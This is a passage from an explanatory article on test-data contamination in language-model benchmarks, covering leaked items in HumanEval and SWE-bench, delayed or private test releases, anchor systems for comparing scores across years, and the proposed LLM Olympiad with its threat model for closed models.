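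Without exposure, the models got about 25% right, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain barely changed when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when their table layouts or programming interfaces were changed. Organisers therefore can't clean an old test set just by paraphrasing it. The effect may differ in size on ordinary benchmarks, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times and used tasks that reasoning could not solve.

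The clearest recent evidence that test data leaks comes from models that write out test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each received a few solved examples and one test question, and kept writing after answering it. The paper counted another test item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems, sometimes in the original order and with a spelling mistake intact. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with no credit for leaked items.

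| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last, but this doesn't prove that it is the weakest model. The adjustment counts every leaked item as wrong, although the model could surely have solved some of them without the leak. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks, so a model that has learned a problem with a different solution still gets credit for it. Only 6.1% of HumanEval+ counted as leaked for ERNIE, although that benchmark reuses HumanEval's problems. The results prove that these test sets reached the training data, but they don't give a reliable corrected ranking.

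Hidden grading rules can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi K3.1 Pro solve 63 computer tasks, and an automatic judge found that the model had stated rules from the hidden tests in nine of them, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. In a separate check, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody. Its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention none of them.

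OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem in a benchmark that takes its tasks from public software projects. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 had learned about it from the software's release notes, so keeping the benchmark private wouldn't have prevented this.

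OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later reported that leading models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Better models, contamination or both could explain the rise, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

### How long should organisers wait?

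Publishing the test data lets other researchers find mistakes in the labels and reproduce the results. Keeping the data private protects its value as a test, but outsiders have to trust the organisers. Organisers can compromise by delaying the release. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, the test would hardly distinguish good models.

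*M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, instead keeps its test set private behind a public leaderboard and releases only sample items. This is better for repeated testing, although teams can still overfit to the scores they receive. The paper also points out that contamination can't be undone, so the decision to open a test set is irreversible.

OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and canary strings, unique codes that developers can search for to remove a file from their training data. Both help prevent accidental collection. But a canary string works only if every copy keeps it and developers filter for it, and a password no longer protects the test set once someone posts the contents elsewhere. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that copies of new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories and discussion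 forums.

### The original ranking and later scores

Suppose system A beats system B by 80 to 77 in July 2025, and the organisers publish the labels in August. A year later, a new model, C, scores 84 on the same items. A and B could not have learned the published labels, so their comparison is as good as it was in July. But C's developers may have collected their training text after August, so its four-point lead over A may come partly from memorised labels.

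A system's score on an old test set can be inflated even if its developers removed every test item from the training data, because they may have used the set to choose between methods. WMT recommends its past test sets as development data, and *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a team that used the 2025 set to compare ways of choosing between candidate translations. This is a sensible use of old data, but it makes the team's score on the 2025 set a development score.

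Organisers who keep a leaderboard open after the event should therefore list later entries separately, with the release dates of the models they use. *MathArena* marks every model released after the competition it is tested on. A later release date is only a warning sign, because the model may not have seen the test data. Release dates are also safer to use than developers' stated cutoffs for training data.

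WMT's 2026 data may also be biased as a benchmark. WMT says that any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or a program has selected and reviewed. A metric that compares new translations with these references could favour systems similar to the one that produced the reference. The official ranking avoids this problem because people judge the translations.

### Comparing one year with the next

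New items each year solve the problem of old labels but change the difficulty of the test. If the winner scores 82 one year and 78 the next, the systems may have got worse, or the questions harder. Organisers can find out by running an old system, called an anchor, on the new data. In this invented example, the anchor is exactly the same system in both years:

| System | Last year's test | This year's test |
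|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 80 | 70 |
| Winner of that year | 82 | 78 |
| Winner's lead over the anchor | 2 | 8 |

The anchor hasn't changed, so its ten-point fall suggests that the new test is harder. If it is ten points harder for every system, this year's winner would have scored about 88 on last year's test:

78 + (80 − 70) = 88

The winning score fell by four points, but the winner is about six points better than last year's.

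Adding the same number of points to every score may be wrong, since a strong system has less room to improve. Another method compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. This year's winner has odds of 78/22, or 3.55, and the anchor has 70/30, or 2.33, so the winner's odds are 1.52 times as high. Last year the anchor's odds were 80/20, or 4. Multiplying by 1.52 gives 6.08, which corresponds to a score of 86. Progress appears clear under both methods, but its estimated size differs.

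If each test has 1,000 independent items, the standard error of each lead over the anchor is about 1.3 points by Wang's rule of thumb. The standard error of the change in the lead is then √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a six-point change.

A correction based on a single anchor system can still be wrong. If the new test contains more slang and the anchor is unusually bad at slang, its score will fall further than other systems' scores. Organisers could detect this by using several anchors of different kinds. If the scores of three anchors fall by 9, 10 and 11 points, a ten-point correction is reasonable. If they fall by 3, 10 and 17, no single correction suits every system, and the organisers should compare years separately for each type of text.

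Last year's items may by now be in the training data of this year's winner, so it is safer to run an old, unchanged system on this year's items. That system can't have learned from items written after its developers finished it. When people do the scoring, they also have to judge the old system's new outputs alongside those of the current systems, because scoring methods can change between years. WMT switched to side-by-side judging in 2026, so scores could have changed even if the texts were equally difficult.

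WMT has suitable anchors because its rules required the constrained teams of 2025 to publish their weights. Closed models are much less reliable anchors. If a company withdraws its model, the organisers can't run it on new questions. If the company changes the model but keeps its name, the comparison can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the new test is 14 points harder, but the company has improved the anchor by four points. The anchor again falls from 80 to 70, so the organisers correct for ten points instead of 14. They would put this year's winner at 88 on last year's scale instead of 92.

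If a company has altered its model, rerunning it on last year's test might reveal the change, but a higher score could also mean that the company has since trained the model on the published answers. For 2026, WMT planned to include more open models and fewer proprietary ones among the systems it runs itself, which would give later organisers more reference systems to rerun.

### The LLM Olympiad proposal

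Cruz and Aji's proposal of March 2026 is an attempt to keep even the kind of task secret. They take the idea from olympiads for school students, who know the rules and the general subject but see the problems only on the day. Their LLM Olympiad would work as follows:

1. Researchers propose difficult tasks in confidence. Normally, they may not enter a model in the same round.
2. A small committee chooses the tasks, encrypts them and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can later check that nobody has changed it.
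3. Teams submit a finished model, or commit to a fixed version of one that runs on their own servers.
4. The organisers test all entries with one program, under the same limits on time and output.
5. They publish the scores, then the tasks, the scoring code and the test program.

Teams would know the input and output formats, time limits and scoring policy in advance, but not whether the task would be information extraction, reasoning or something else. A model track would exclude outside tools. A system track would allow tools such as search, but every call would go through a gateway where the organisers could limit and record it.

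Organisers of a shared task announce the problem months ahead so that teams can build something for it. Teams in the IOL-AI Challenge knew to prepare for linguistics puzzles, even though the problems themselves were secret. Cruz and Aji want to test general readiness, so they choose not to measure how well a team can adapt to a known problem. A hospital that wants the best program for summarising patient records would learn more from a shared task on that job, while an Olympiad would be more relevant to someone choosing a general model for work they can't fully predict.

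Keeping task types secret doesn't make a small selection of tasks representative. Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 items each. Suppose the gap between two models varies across task types with a standard deviation of 10 points. With eight randomly chosen types, the standard error of the average gap is 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, even if each task has unlimited items. Only adding more task types would reduce it. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a small event gives only a snapshot, and recommend reporting results separately for each task.

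They also argue that with one test program, differences in scores would reflect differences between models. That is too strong, because conditions that are the same for every entry can still suit some models better than others. Kocmi and colleagues recognised this when they gave specialised translation models a generic prompt.

Cruz and Aji's threat model, a list of ways the event could go wrong, only partly covers closed models. It includes the risk that a company could change its model during the test, or secretly pass the questions to other components or tools. They would ask companies to commit to a version, and would keep the test period short and rank closed models separately as results with lower assurance. They would also repeat some questions to check whether the answers stay the same. But random output can change an answer when the model hasn't changed, and a model that secretly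 uses a search tool may answer consistently. Cruz and Aji accept that these measures can't detect hidden routing or tools, and reserve their strongest claims for open models that the organisers run.

The threat model doesn't address what happens once a company has received the secret questions. If the organisers discover a fault in the test program, their rules require them to fix it and rerun every entry. An open model on the organisers' computers is still frozen for the second run, but a company running a closed model already has the questions and could prepare answers, so its second run would no longer be a sealed test. Organisers could use reserve tasks for closed models, but then open and closed models would no longer face the same test.

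The proposal is still untested, and Cruz and Aji say it needs a pilot. The proposal would also make comparisons between years harder, because the types of task would change along with the items. Anchors could fall by very different amounts from year to year, depending on which skills the new tasks required.
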